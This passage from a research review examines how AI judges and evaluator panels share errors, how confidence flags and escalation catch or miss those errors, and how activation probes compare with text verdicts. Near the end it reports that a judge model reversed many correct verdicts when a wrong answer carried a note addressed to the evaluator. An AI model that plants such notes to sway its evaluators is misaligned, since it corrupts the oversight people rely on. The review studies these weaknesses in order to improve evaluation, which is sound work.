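More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often. According to Kim and colleagues' regression for Helm, two models of average accuracy from different companies give the same wrong answer 60% of the time. This rises to 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate and falls to 52% if both are one standard deviation less accurate. Coming from the same company adds only two percentage points.

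Nobody has firmly established why. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models, even when they compared only models from different developers. The models' mistakes were only slightly more alike on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain much of the trend. It could contribute if strong models miss only hard questions and those questions often have one tempting wrong answer. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. Kim and colleagues point to research showing that different language models develop similar internal representations of text, which might lead them to the same mistakes.

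The overlap can be even larger in a specialized field. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 four-option questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so on about 14% the vote was wrong even though some model had the correct answer.

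Here, too, at least one model disagreed with the majority on most of its errors (at least 43 of 48), since all 15 models were wrong on only five questions. But the models also split on 205 of the 305 questions. The two weakest models were wrong on about 42% of questions, so much of this dissent was probably their mistakes, and experts reviewing these splits would have spent much of their time confirming correct answers. A few questions were unfair to all the models, for example because they referred to a resolution that the prompt didn't include.

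### When judges share the author's mistakes

Judges often grade answers written by another language model, and they may overlook mistakes they would have made themselves. Goel and colleagues tested this with a measure of similarity called CAPA (*chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement*).

For each multiple-choice question, they take the probability that each model gives to every option, multiply the two models' probabilities for the same option, and add up the products. This is the chance that the models would agree if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. The average over all questions is the observed agreement. They compare it with the agreement expected from two unrelated models that are equally accurate:

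chance agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) × average of 1/(number of options − 1)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option. Then

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The result is 0 for unrelated models and 1 for models that always agree.

Suppose two models answer 100 questions with four options each, always with full confidence. Each gets 80 right, both are right on 72, and both are wrong on 12. Chance agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3 = 0.653. If the models give the same wrong answer on 9 of the 12, they agree on 81 questions and CAPA is 0.45. If they always give different wrong answers, they agree on 72 questions and CAPA is 0.19. A measure that only records whether each answer is right or wrong would not distinguish these cases, but a disagreement flag would miss the 9 questions with the same wrong answer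 in the first case and no errors in the second.

Goel and colleagues then had nine judges mark free-text answers from other models as right or wrong, without seeing the correct answers. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this was deserved, since the more similar models also tended to be more accurate, but the correlations were still between 0.35 and 0.65 after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For instance, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, even though the small Qwen model was right less often on multiple-choice versions of the questions (41%, compared with 51% for the Llama model).

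Kim and colleagues found a related pattern when they used one model as the judge and treated its answers as the answer key. This overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because their mistakes counted as correct whenever the judge had made the same ones. It also understated the accuracy of stronger models, which lost credit for every question they got right and the judge got wrong.

A panel of judges can therefore be most lenient toward the errors it most needs to catch. If the model that wrote the answer and all the judges have learned the same false claim, the model will write it and the judges will accept it unanimously. If that model is also on the panel, replacing it with another company's model doesn't fully solve this, because the replacement may have learned the same claim.

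### Questions that defeat every model

CAPA and the other measures above mostly compare two models at a time, but a disagreement flag misses an error only when the whole panel makes it. Chen proved that pairwise correlations can't determine how often this happens, and for real models, estimates based on them get worse as the panel grows. Chen drew random panels of different sizes from the 67 models and used their pairwise correlations to predict how often every member would fail on the same mathematics problem. The prediction was right for two models, but for all 67, the actual rate was about 2.5 times the predicted rate.

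The format of the question also affects how often models fail together. Chen removed the answer options from 79 graduate-level science questions, so that 18 models had to write their own answers. For 10 of the 79 questions (12.7%, with a 95% interval of 6% to 22%), every model answered wrongly. This had happened with almost no questions in the multiple-choice version.

Lucky guesses are a likely reason. If 18 models guess independently and at random on a four-option question, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one gets it right. Multiple-choice tests can therefore make it look as if at least one model in the panel can always work out the answer.

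Five AI judges graded the free-text answers by majority vote. The share of questions that every model failed depended heavily on this rule. It would have been 24% if an answer had needed approval from all five judges, and 4% if approval from one had been enough.

### Stronger judges repeat confident errors

All these studies used questions with a set answer, but many judges grade open-ended work against a rubric. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) examined whether a different kind of evaluator makes different mistakes on such work. They compared Jev, a "decision model" from the company TypeSafe, with three inexpensive language-model judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on benchmarks with human ratings. Jev returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text or reasoning.

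The test used Jev's 12 most confident wrong verdicts from each of seven sets of essays, dialogues and other texts. The three language-model judges repeated Jev's wrong answer in 242 of their 252 verdicts on these items (96.0%). If their errors had been independent of Jev's, about 50% would have matched. The same companies' higher-priced models did hardly better, at 94.8%, and telling the cheaper judges to reason harder raised their share to 97.2%.

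Many of these errors may be matters of opinion. Of the 72 confident errors on items with several human raters, 62 were on items where the raters had disagreed with each other. The judges agreed with one another on these items, but their answer differed from the human average.

The judges' shared standard explains some of the overlap. Jev and the language-model judges scored texts lower than people did on six of the seven sets. On one set of learners' essays, 36% of the marks people gave were at the two highest levels, compared with at most 4.2% for each of these judges. Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that the human raters followed conventions the written rubric left out. If so, the shared error comes from the instructions, and adding another judge with the same rubric would not reveal it.

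Perplexity's Decider, another decision model, was an exception on the essays. It gave the same mark as people 47% to 51% of the time, compared with 13% to 30% for the other judges. A panel that included it would have disagreed on many of the marks that were too low. The researchers can't explain this result. On most of the other sets, the language-model judges made the same errors that the Decider made confidently.

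### Choosing a more varied panel

Choosing each judge from a different company, the simplest way to vary a panel, would have done little to reduce shared errors among Kohli's judges. Pairs from the same company had an error correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for pairs from different companies. The three most correlated pairs were all from different companies, with Claude and Gemini the highest at 0.60. Keeping only the most accurate judge from each of the seven families reduced the effective number of votes from 2.18 to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items. Gorbett and colleagues likewise found that pairing evaluators across families barely lowers false agreement.

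A team could instead select judges by how differently they write. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, do this with file compression. If two replies have a similar structure, a compression program can store them together in much less space than separately. For replies x and y with compressed sizes C(x) and C(y), the distance is

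(C(x and y together) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)) / the larger of C(x) and C(y)

If two replies compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately and 700 bytes together, the distance between them is (700 − 400)/500 = 0.6. To remove the effects of length and character frequency, Tieman and Markou repeat the calculation with the characters shuffled and keep only the part of the original distance that the shuffled distance doesn't predict.

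Researchers measured how differently 38 models wrote their replies to 100 open-ended prompts, then compared the same models' answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. Pairs of models that wrote more differently gave the same wrong answer less often, although the relationship was modest. Differences in the replies' meaning did not help predict shared errors once the researchers accounted for differences in structure.

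The 200 most varied of all 501,942 possible five-model panels were compared with equally capable panels. By majority vote, the varied panels gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for the others. They also gave slightly more correct answers, 72.4 compared with 71.6. In the remaining cases, no answer got three votes.

This improves voting but not flagging. When Tieman and Markou required four of the five models to agree, the varied panels settled fewer questions, and the answers they settled on were no more likely to be right. A team that sent the unsettled cases to experts would pay for more reviews without getting more reliable verdicts on the rest. The experiment tested models answering questions, and a panel of judges grading outputs might behave differently.

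### Panels of small judges and the best single judge

Verga and colleagues found that a panel of small judges did better than a single large one and cost much less. This seems hard to reconcile with the evidence above, but Kohli argues that there is no contradiction because the study compared panels with the *average* individual judge.

On MNLI, the nine judges were right 67.5% of the time on average and their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, so using the panel was better than picking one of its members at random. But the best judge alone reached 71.8%, and on the other three datasets the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points. Votes from weaker judges with similar errors can outweigh the judge that is right. Removing Gemini raised the panel's accuracy on MNLI by 1.3 points, and removing any one of five other judges also raised it.

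Chen's experiments suggest that a panel can improve on its best member when its members are similar in quality. Among 455 groups of three models, which often differed a lot in quality, a majority vote was on average 10 points less accurate than the group's best model on a hard benchmark and 2 points less accurate on an easier mix. When Chen combined three models of similar quality, their vote was 2.7 points more accurate than a vote among three answers from the single best model. The error correlation was 0.42 between the different models and 0.80 between repeated answers from the best model.

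A team needs labelled examples from its own task to find out which judge is best. If it has none, a panel is a reasonable protection against picking a bad judge. A team that has labelled examples could take its verdicts from the best judge and use the others only to flag outputs for experts. Kohli reports error rates by level of agreement only for the majority verdict, so it is unclear how many of the best judge's errors these flags would catch.

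### Cleverer ways to combine the votes

A majority vote gives every judge the same weight. The Dawid–Skene method, from 1979, is meant to improve on this without known correct answers. It starts with a rough guess at those answers, such as the majority votes, and uses it to estimate how often each judge confuses one label with another. It then uses these estimates to revise the guess, giving more weight to judges that seem reliable, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

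The method assumes that, given the correct answer, judges err independently. Suppose three of five judges make the same mistake on some items. They form the majority on those items, so the method's first guess is wrong and the two judges that were right look unreliable. The next round gives those two less weight, which makes the error harder to correct.

Kohli tried this and two methods that learn their weights from labelled items:

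| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Dawid–Skene | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
| Weights based on accuracy | 72.2% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Weights based on error correlations | 72.4% | 78.4% | 86.2% | 94.1% |

On AlphaNLI, Dawid–Skene closed 10.5% of the gap to the accuracy predicted for independent judges, but on MNLI it did worse than a simple vote.

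Weighting each judge's vote by its accuracy changed almost nothing because the accuracies were so close, ranging only from 64.4% to 71.8% on MNLI. With weights proportional to accuracy, the five weakest judges have a combined weight of 3.30 and the four strongest have 2.78. Five votes therefore always beat four, so the weights can do little more than break ties, and only 11 of the 1,000 items had a tie.

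Correlation-based weighting gives a judge less weight if its errors overlap with those of the other judges. It closed a fifth of the gap on RewardBench but lost 2.5 points on AlphaNLI, and Kohli considers the weights unstable.

*CARE* was designed for correlated judges and separates quality from the influences they share. In tests on 12 benchmarks, it reduced the error of existing methods by up to 26.8%. Kohli did not run it but expects it to face the same limit. If the largest reduction carried over to the MNLI panel, the panel's error rate would fall from 28% to about 20%, compared with 6% for independent judges.

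How well *CARE* works depends on what the judges have in common. For continuous scores, it first separates links between particular judges from influences that affect many of them, then treats the strongest widespread influence as quality. If the judges respond more strongly to length than to quality, the method would mistake length for quality. As a safeguard, the paper suggests using a small set of human ratings, which can show which influence is quality.

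But human ratings used in this way can't help if *CARE* has failed to separate the influences. The proof for continuous scores assumes that quality and each bias affect the judges in sufficiently different (mathematically, orthogonal) patterns. Suppose that all the judges are equally noisy and that better quality raises all their scores by the same amount. A bias that fits the assumption would then have to raise some judges' scores and lower others', which would also make the judges disagree. If a bias instead raises every judge's score equally, it has the same pattern as quality, and *CARE* can't separate them.

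## Does a judge's own confidence show where it is wrong?

A team that can't trust its panel's agreement can use a single judge and send experts the verdicts with the lowest confidence. This sometimes works well. In one test of Jev, TypeSafe's decision model, the least confident third of the verdicts contained 85% of the errors. In other tests, choosing verdicts by low confidence was no better at finding errors than choosing at random.

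### Three measures of confidence

The simplest measure is *stated confidence*: the prompt asks the judge to add a number from 0 to 100 to its verdict. *Verdict probability* is the probability that the model assigns to the word it gives as its verdict, for example 97% to "A" and 3% to "B". *Self-agreement* takes more calls. The team asks the judge the same question K times, with random sampling switched on, and computes

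self-agreement = samples that give the most common answer / K

The probability a judge assigns to its verdict was long the usual recommendation for measuring its confidence, but many judges don't provide it. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) notes that Anthropic has never offered it for Claude and that Google withdrew it with Gemini 3.1 Pro. According to *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026), OpenAI's reasoning models provide it only when users turn reasoning off.

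Even when a judge's verdict probability is available, it may be of little use for finding wrong verdicts. Qi and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini check claims against source texts, write out its analysis and return a verdict in a fixed format. More than 99% of the verdict probabilities were above 0.999. Their AUROC for detecting wrong verdicts was between 0.37 and 0.52 on three datasets, where 0.5 is random. The written analysis has usually determined the verdict before the judge gives it, so the probability may show only that the verdict follows from the analysis.

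The judge's written analysis was a better guide to its errors. Qi and colleagues measured what share of its steps supported the final verdict, how evenly the claims split, and whether quoted passages appeared in the source. They used labelled verdicts to learn how to weight these measures, and AUROC rose to between 0.72 and 0.91. On three criteria from the evaluation system of the job site Indeed, where they work, they flagged 17% to 23% of GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts and caught 71% to 88% of the errors. They used the thresholds that best separated right verdicts from wrong ones, so thresholds fixed in advance would probably do somewhat worse. The method also needs an analysis with steps to check. Its AUROC was only 0.46 when GPT-4.1-mini judged whether a text promised too much.

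AI judges have a reputation for overstating their confidence. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) tested GPT-4-turbo on two sets of human preferences and found that its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.55, barely better than random. Hsiao found that newer models do better when the prompt warns the judge that it has been overconfident and asks it to argue for both verdicts before choosing. The prompt reduced Claude Sonnet 4.5's calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) from 8.9% to 3.8%. Older models, including GPT-4.1, became less accurate with the same prompt.

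A flag based on a judge's confidence can fail even if the judge is well calibrated. A judge that is right 80% of the time and states 80% confidence in every verdict is perfectly calibrated, but experts can't use its confidence to choose which verdicts to read.

### Why repeated samples repeat a mistake

Self-agreement compares repeated samples from one model, so all the samples share whatever the model has learned wrongly. If the model gives a particular wrong answer with a probability of 90%, about 45 of 50 samples will contain it. Taking 500 samples would estimate that probability more precisely, but the answer would be no more likely to be right. Chen measured an error correlation of 0.80 between repeated answers, which makes 50 answers equivalent to only 50/(1 + 49 × 0.8) ≈ 1.2 independent votes.

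*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) measured how well a model's self-agreement predicts correctness, using 265,000 samples that 53 people on a graduate computer science course collected. They drew 50 samples per question from GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option graduate-level science questions, and AIME, a mathematics competition with whole-number answers. The models were answering questions rather than judging answers, but judges repeat mistakes for the same reason.

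The rank correlation between self-agreement and a correct majority answer was positive in all 12 combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, but it ranged only from 0.20 to 0.59. These are some of the results on GPQA:

| | Majority answer right | Rank correlation | Answers with at least 80% self-agreement | Of these, wrong | Share of all errors that have high self-agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
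| GPT-4.1 nano | 40% | 0.21 | 50% | 50% | 42% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52% | 0.35 | 62% | 36% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning step by step | 58% | 0.38 | 59% | 28% | 39% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 0.20 | 77% | 48% | 71% |

The last column is calculated from the others. Experts who read only the 23% of GPT-4.1's answers with low self-agreement would see 29% of its errors, hardly more than the 23% expected from a random sample of the same size. GPT-4.1 agreed with itself more often than mini did but was no more accurate. Ding also tried sending the smaller models' answers with low self-agreement to GPT-4.1. At best, this gave 36% correct answers, while using mini for everything gave 40%.

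OpenAI released these models in April 2025, and they don't reason at length before answering unless prompted to. Ding ran a smaller check on three newer Claude models, asking each of 48 GPQA questions ten times. Opus 4.7 had high self-agreement on 88% of the questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong, compared with 20% of Sonnet 4.6's high-agreement answers. Some of GPQA's official answers may be wrong, which would make all these error rates too high.

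GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong on 28% of the questions for every person who asked, even though they had written their own prompts. Changing the order of the options made more difference. When Ding shuffled them on 48 questions, mini's majority answer kept the same content in every order only 35% of the time, so part of its self-agreement came from favoring certain positions.

Varying the question can expose errors that repetition misses. Li and colleagues sent 96 repeated requests to Jev, and no verdict changed. Swapping the order of the two answers changed 11% of its verdicts on JudgeBench, a benchmark of difficult comparisons with one correct answer. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, more than half of the verdicts that changed after a swap had a confidence of at least 0.9. Averaging its probabilities over both orders raised the AUROC for finding its errors from 0.82 to 0.91 and required one extra call.

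No measure of confidence is clearly the best. On 50 GPQA questions, Ding found rank correlations with correctness of 0.31 for self-agreement, 0.21 for stated confidence, and 0.19 for the probability the model gave to "True" when asked about its own answer. With so few questions, these differences could be due to chance.

### Ignorance or real disagreement?

A judge's low confidence can come from its own ignorance or from real disagreement among experts, and only the first is a good reason to pay for an expert label. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) separates the two with a Bayesian regression.

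The judge first predicts how a group of experts would split over an item. The regression treats this prediction as equivalent to some number of real labels, which Lail calls *trust*. Suppose the judge predicts that 60% would say yes, and trust is 5. The prediction then counts as three yes labels and two no labels. If two experts have already said no, the total is three yes and four no, so the estimate falls to 43%.

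The regression estimates how much to trust each prediction by finding the values that best explain the labels already collected. The logarithm of trust is a weighted sum of features, which can include the judge's stated confidence, how much its predictions vary when the prompt is reworded, how many labels the item has, and how closely the item resembles labelled ones.

This makes it possible to estimate what another label is worth. Suppose two items both have an estimated split of 50–50. The first estimate rests only on a prediction worth 5 labels, and the second on such a prediction plus 10 real labels. Total uncertainty is one bit for both, so a rule based on it can't choose between them. If N is the total evidence and G is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares, one more label reduces the expected squared error by

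G / (N + 1)²

Here G is 0.5, which gives 0.5/36 = 0.014 for the first item and 0.5/256 = 0.002 for the second, so the same label is worth about seven times as much on the first.

Lail, of Composo AI, tested the method with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. The first test used 500 imaginary three-sided dice whose biases Lail knew. GPT-5.6 Terra read a description of each die, predicted how 100 rolls would turn out, and stated its confidence. When the description contained no information, its average confidence was 91 out of 100. When the description revealed only that the dice were weighted, its confidence dropped to 0.4, although its predictions were about as inaccurate. With a detailed description, its predictions were nearly perfect, but its confidence was only 15. Without any information, the model may have been reporting its confidence that an equal split among the three sides was the best guess,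 rather than how close that guess was likely to be.

Collecting more labels for the dice with the lowest stated confidence was no better than choosing dice at random. The regression's estimate of ignorance did track the real errors (rank correlation 0.66) and was almost unrelated to how unpredictable the dice were.

The second test used ChaosNLI, which contains 3,113 sentence pairs, each labeled by 100 people. Lail revealed between 0 and 10 labels per item and used each rule to choose a tenth of the items for another label. Error here is the gap between the estimated and real label splits, summed over the chosen items.

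| Rule for choosing items | Error removed |
|---|---|
| Greatest estimated ignorance | 15.0 |
| Fewest labels so far | 14.3 |
| Random | 8.3 |
| Greatest total uncertainty | 8.2 |
| Lowest stated confidence | 8.1 |

Choosing items by ignorance removed 83% more error than choosing by total uncertainty, but choosing the items with the fewest labels did practically as well. The regression gave every prediction about the same weight, equal to roughly five labels, so the ranking by ignorance mostly followed the label counts. The 83% figure is also exploratory. Lail's planned comparison ranked items by the value of one more label, and that ranking's lead over total uncertainty was inconclusive.

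This is a serious limit for a team flagging new outputs. None of those outputs has a label yet, so label counts can't distinguish between them. The regression would help only if it could learn which predictions to trust less. Lail knows of no public dataset that could test this on real human labels.

### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

Jung and colleagues showed that even an imperfect confidence measure can support a guarantee, although the results so far make confidence look like a poor flag for errors. A team first chooses how often the accepted verdicts must agree with people, say 90% of the time. It then uses a few hundred human labels to find the lowest confidence threshold for accepting verdicts that meets this target.

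The procedure starts with a very strict threshold and lowers it step by step. At each step, it counts how many accepted verdicts in the labelled sample disagree with the human majority and computes an upper limit on the true disagreement rate. This limit is the highest rate at which so few disagreements would still have, say, a 10% chance of occurring. When the limit exceeds the target, the procedure stops and the team uses the previous threshold. Suppose one threshold accepts 200 labelled items, with 12 disagreements. The observed rate is 6% and the upper limit is about 8.8%, so the threshold passes. The next, lower threshold accepts 250 items, with 20 disagreements. The observed rate is only 8%, but the upper limit is about 10.7%, so this threshold fails and the team uses the first one.

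Jung and colleagues proved that the threshold chosen this way meets the target with at least 90% probability. The proof works for almost any confidence measure, as long as errors tend to increase as confidence falls. The guarantee still holds with a weak measure, but the judge accepts few verdicts and leaves the rest for someone else.

To accept more verdicts, they developed a better measure of confidence. They show the judge five examples labelled by one annotator, ask how that person would judge the new item, and repeat this for five annotators. The confidence is the average probability of the winning verdict. With GPT-4-turbo on one dataset, this measure had an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.64 for verdict probability. Examples with random labels reached 0.71, so most of the gain on that dataset seems to come from varying the prompt.

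In Jung and colleagues' main test, Mistral-7B compared pairs of summaries first and handed the items it was not confident about to GPT-3.5, which did the same with GPT-4-turbo. GPT-4-turbo could also leave items undecided. With 500 human labels and a target of 90%, the procedure met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data and settled 55.7% of the items. Simply accepting every judgment to which GPT-4-turbo assigned a probability above 90% met the target in only 42% of the splits. The researchers work at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, neither of which made any of the three judges.

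The guarantee covers only the average. Among 1,000 accepted verdicts, 100 could be wrong, with no indication of which ones. They could all concern the same topic, such as drug doses, while the judge is nearly perfect on everything else. The guarantee also covers only agreement with people, so it misses mistakes that the annotators share with the judge.

The procedure also assumes that the new outputs come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. Jung and colleagues tested a mild change, in which the new answers came from different chatbots than the labelled ones. The procedure still met its targets more than 90% of the time. Training a model against the judge changes the outputs much more. In Rentschler and Roberts' experiment, a threshold set beforehand would have accepted more and more wrong answers as the evaluator's probability of "Yes" rose.

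### Sending uncertain verdicts to a stronger judge

Three studies from late 2026 tested confidence flags on newer judges. Each accepted a cheap decision model's confident verdicts and sent the rest to a more expensive language model. All three tested Jev, and none of the researchers works for TypeSafe, which sells it. Li and colleagues work at Carnegie Mellon University, which funded them along with a US government standards institute. They also received free credits from OpenAI, which sells GPT-6, their stronger judge.

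Jev judged 4,850 items from public benchmarks. On the 3,744 items where its confidence was at least 0.9, it was right 94.7% of the time, about as often as GPT-6 (94.4%). On the other 1,106, Jev was right 67.7% of the time and GPT-6 75.0%. Using GPT-6 for only those 1,106 items and Jev for the rest gave an accuracy of 90.2%, slightly above GPT-6 alone, for a third of the cost. Spending the same amount on GPT-6 for randomly chosen items gave 89.0%, so choosing items by Jev's confidence added 1.2 percentage points.

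That gain understates how well the flag finds errors, because GPT-6 also gets some of the escalated items wrong. If experts read those items instead, the more important figure is how many of Jev's errors are among them. Li and colleagues report this for thresholds they had fixed before seeing the test data:

| | Jev's accuracy | Items escalated | Share of Jev's errors among them |
|---|---|---|---|
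| RewardBench (chat, safety, reasoning) | 92.8% | 25% | 82% |
| JudgeBench (difficult correctness) | 81.3% | 65% | 90% |
| Live test on two new sets of tasks | 76.1% | 74% | 93% |

On RewardBench, the escalated quarter contains more than three times as many errors as a random quarter would. In the live test, the flagged items include nearly all the errors, but only because three quarters of the items are flagged. A random selection of that size would contain 74% of the errors. Escalating by confidence therefore saves the most expert time where the judge is already accurate.

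Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, found a similar pattern with a newer version of Jev and a decision model from Perplexity, using Claude Opus 5.5 as the stronger judge. On LLMBar, which tests whether answers follow instructions, escalating 17% of items to Opus was enough to match its score. On JudgeBench, escalating 60% scored 92.3%, below the 94.4% that Opus scored alone. The two models' confidence identified their own errors with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.90, compared with 0.63 to 0.81 for a small 4-billion-parameter model. Subramanian works at Scale AI, a data-labelling company.

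Rao and Callison-Burch, at the University of Pennsylvania, got weaker results on rubric grading. Jev's confidence had an AUROC of only 0.57 to 0.70 on six sets of texts with graded criteria. On the learners' essays, where Jev's marks were mostly too low, it was 0.49. Even with thresholds chosen in hindsight, sending uncertain verdicts to an inexpensive language model beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points. The language models shared most of Jev's confident errors, so escalating those errors would have helped little.

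The difference is probably due in part to the tasks. Most of Li and colleagues' items had one answer that was clearly better or correct, while the rubric marks were often matters of degree that the human raters disagreed about.

### Confident errors

How many errors a confidence flag misses depends heavily on the judge. Li and colleagues counted the errors that each judge made with a confidence of at least 0.9:

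| Share of errors made with high confidence | RewardBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 21% | 12% |
| GPT-6 | 41% | 25% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53% | 68% |

A confidence flag set at 0.9 would miss two thirds of Gemini 3.1 Pro's errors on JudgeBench. But a low share of missed errors doesn't necessarily mean that a judge's confident verdicts are safer. On JudgeBench, 6.5% of Jev's confident verdicts were wrong, compared with 2.0% of GPT-6's, because GPT-6 made fewer errors overall.

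Jev was sometimes wrong even when it was completely confident. It gave its verdict a probability of 1 on 2,332 of the 4,850 items, and about 50 of these verdicts were wrong according to the benchmarks. GPT-6 and Jev were either both right or both wrong on all but two of the 2,332, so a disagreement flag would also have missed nearly all of these errors. Some of these apparent errors are probably mistakes in the benchmarks. A member of the research team rechecked a sample of factual questions without seeing the labels or verdicts, and the evidence didn't support the benchmark's label on 24 of the 26 items that both judges had been marked wrong on.

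Elaborate writing can also make Jev confidently wrong. Its confident verdicts were wrong 1.5% of the time when the better answer was more elaborate, and 7.9% of the time when the worse answer was. Jev also checked 200 general responses for false claims without any source text. It was right 53.5% of the time, close to guessing, but its average confidence was 0.91. The AUROC was 0.498, about chance, so no threshold would have helped.

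Subramanian tested judges on answers designed to manipulate them. Jev had the lowest calibration error in the study, 1.9%, but it reversed 23% of its correct verdicts when the wrong answer included a note addressed to the evaluator. Good calibration on ordinary outputs therefore doesn't guarantee reliable verdicts on outputs that a person or a training process has shaped to win the judge's approval.

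Li and colleagues recommend setting the threshold separately for each kind of task, using about 100 labels. In simulations, the cheapest threshold with a measured accuracy loss of at most two points lost more than two points on new items 40% to 50% of the time. Requiring a pessimistic estimate of the loss to stay within two points reduced this to about 5%.

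## Can anything find the errors on which all evaluators agree?

Several methods find these errors more often than random review does, but they all use information beyond the evaluators' scores or votes. In the largest experiment, Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to rank claims that two evaluators both accepted by how likely they were to be false. Depending on the dataset, 31% to 48% of the top-ranked tenth were false, compared with 5% to 18% of claims chosen at random. But the detector had learned from labelled claims in the same dataset, and it did much worse on new datasets. Without such a method, experts can only review a random sample of the agreed verdicts. Most unanimous verdicts of Kohli's nine judges were right, so most of those reviews would find no error to correct.

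### Reading verdicts from activations

A language model may process a false claim differently from a true one even if it answers "Yes" to both. Gorbett and colleagues therefore compared two ways of getting a verdict from a model. The first asks "Is this claim true?" and takes the probability of "Yes". The second uses a *linear probe*, which computes a weighted sum of the model's *activations*, the internal numbers it computes while processing the text. If two models reach the same wrong answer through different internal computations, their probes might disagree even though the models give the same answer.

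A probe has to learn its weights from labelled claims. A *mass-mean* probe uses the difference between the average activations for true and false claims as its weights. A *logistic* probe uses the weights that best predict the labels.

They tested 15 open-weight models from five families, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. Six of these can reason before answering, but the researchers switched this off. The claims came from five datasets:

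- Geometry of Truth: short factual statements, such as "The city of Krasnodar is in Russia"
- TruthfulQA: answers to questions that invite popular misconceptions
- BoolQ: answers to yes/no questions about a passage
- RTE: claims that one text follows from another
- IMDB: claims that a film review is positive or negative

This gave 498 combinations of model pair and dataset. The models output "Yes" so often that, on average, both models in a pair accepted 30.2% of the false claims. For a fairer comparison, Gorbett and colleagues raised each model's threshold until its text verdicts accepted as many claims as its probe did. False agreement then fell to 13.3% for text verdicts, compared with 9.1% for mass-mean probes.

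The false-agreement formula splits these rates into the overlap that independent errors would produce and the extra overlap from correlated errors. All figures are percentages of false claims. Each type of probe has its own text column because the thresholds differ.

| | Text | Mass-mean probes | Text | Logistic probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap if errors were independent | 9.3 | 5.4 | 10.5 | 4.6 |
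| Extra overlap from correlation | 4.0 | 3.7 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| False agreement | 13.3 | 9.1 | 14.5 | 8.8 |

Nearly all of the improvement is in the first row. The probes made fewer mistakes than the text verdicts, so they had fewer to share, but their mistakes were no more independent. The error correlation was 0.28 for mass-mean probes and 0.25 for text verdicts. Disagreement between two probes exposed only about two fifths of the better probe's errors.

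The probes' higher accuracy isn't surprising, since they were trained on labelled claims and the text verdicts involved no such training. Their advantage also varied by dataset. Mass-mean probes cut false agreement on TruthfulQA from 21.0% to 10.2%, but made no difference on Geometry of Truth and did slightly worse than the text verdicts on BoolQ.

### Different families, same mistakes

Choosing two models from different families lowered the error correlation of mass-mean probes from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. Correlation accounts for about half of false agreement, so reducing it by about a quarter prevents false agreement on only about one false claim in a hundred.

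With logistic probes, the correlation fell from 0.42 within families to 0.35 across families, but false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The rise was partly due to two of the five families containing only one model each. These two models were less accurate than average and could only appear in cross-family pairs. Without them, false agreement for logistic probes was 8.4% both within and across families. The one-point gain for mass-mean probes remained, but it was no longer statistically significant among models of similar size.

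False agreement varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%. Selecting the pair with the least correlated errors can backfire, because weak models' mistakes may be unusual but also more frequent. On BoolQ, the least correlated pair falsely agreed on 12.8% of false claims, compared with 6.3% for the best pair. A team choosing two evaluators therefore needs labels to measure how often they are wrong together.

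### Asking about a claim and its opposite

Gorbett and colleagues can prove without labels that evaluators share some errors. They ask each evaluator separately about two statements of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". An evaluator that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. If two evaluators each accept both statements, they have accepted the same false one, even if nobody knows which one it is.

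Suppose two evaluators judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false statement in 10. In 6 of these, they also both accept the true statement. The check identifies these 6 errors without labels, so false agreement is at least 6%. It misses the other 4, in which at least one evaluator rejects the true statement. If both reject it, their answers are a *shared flip*, meaning they are consistent and confident but reversed.

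No calculation on the same unlabelled answers can raise this lower bound, because a shared flip looks the same as two correct verdicts. If the evaluators accept a common statement in 90 of the 100 pairs, false agreement could be anywhere from 6% to 90%.

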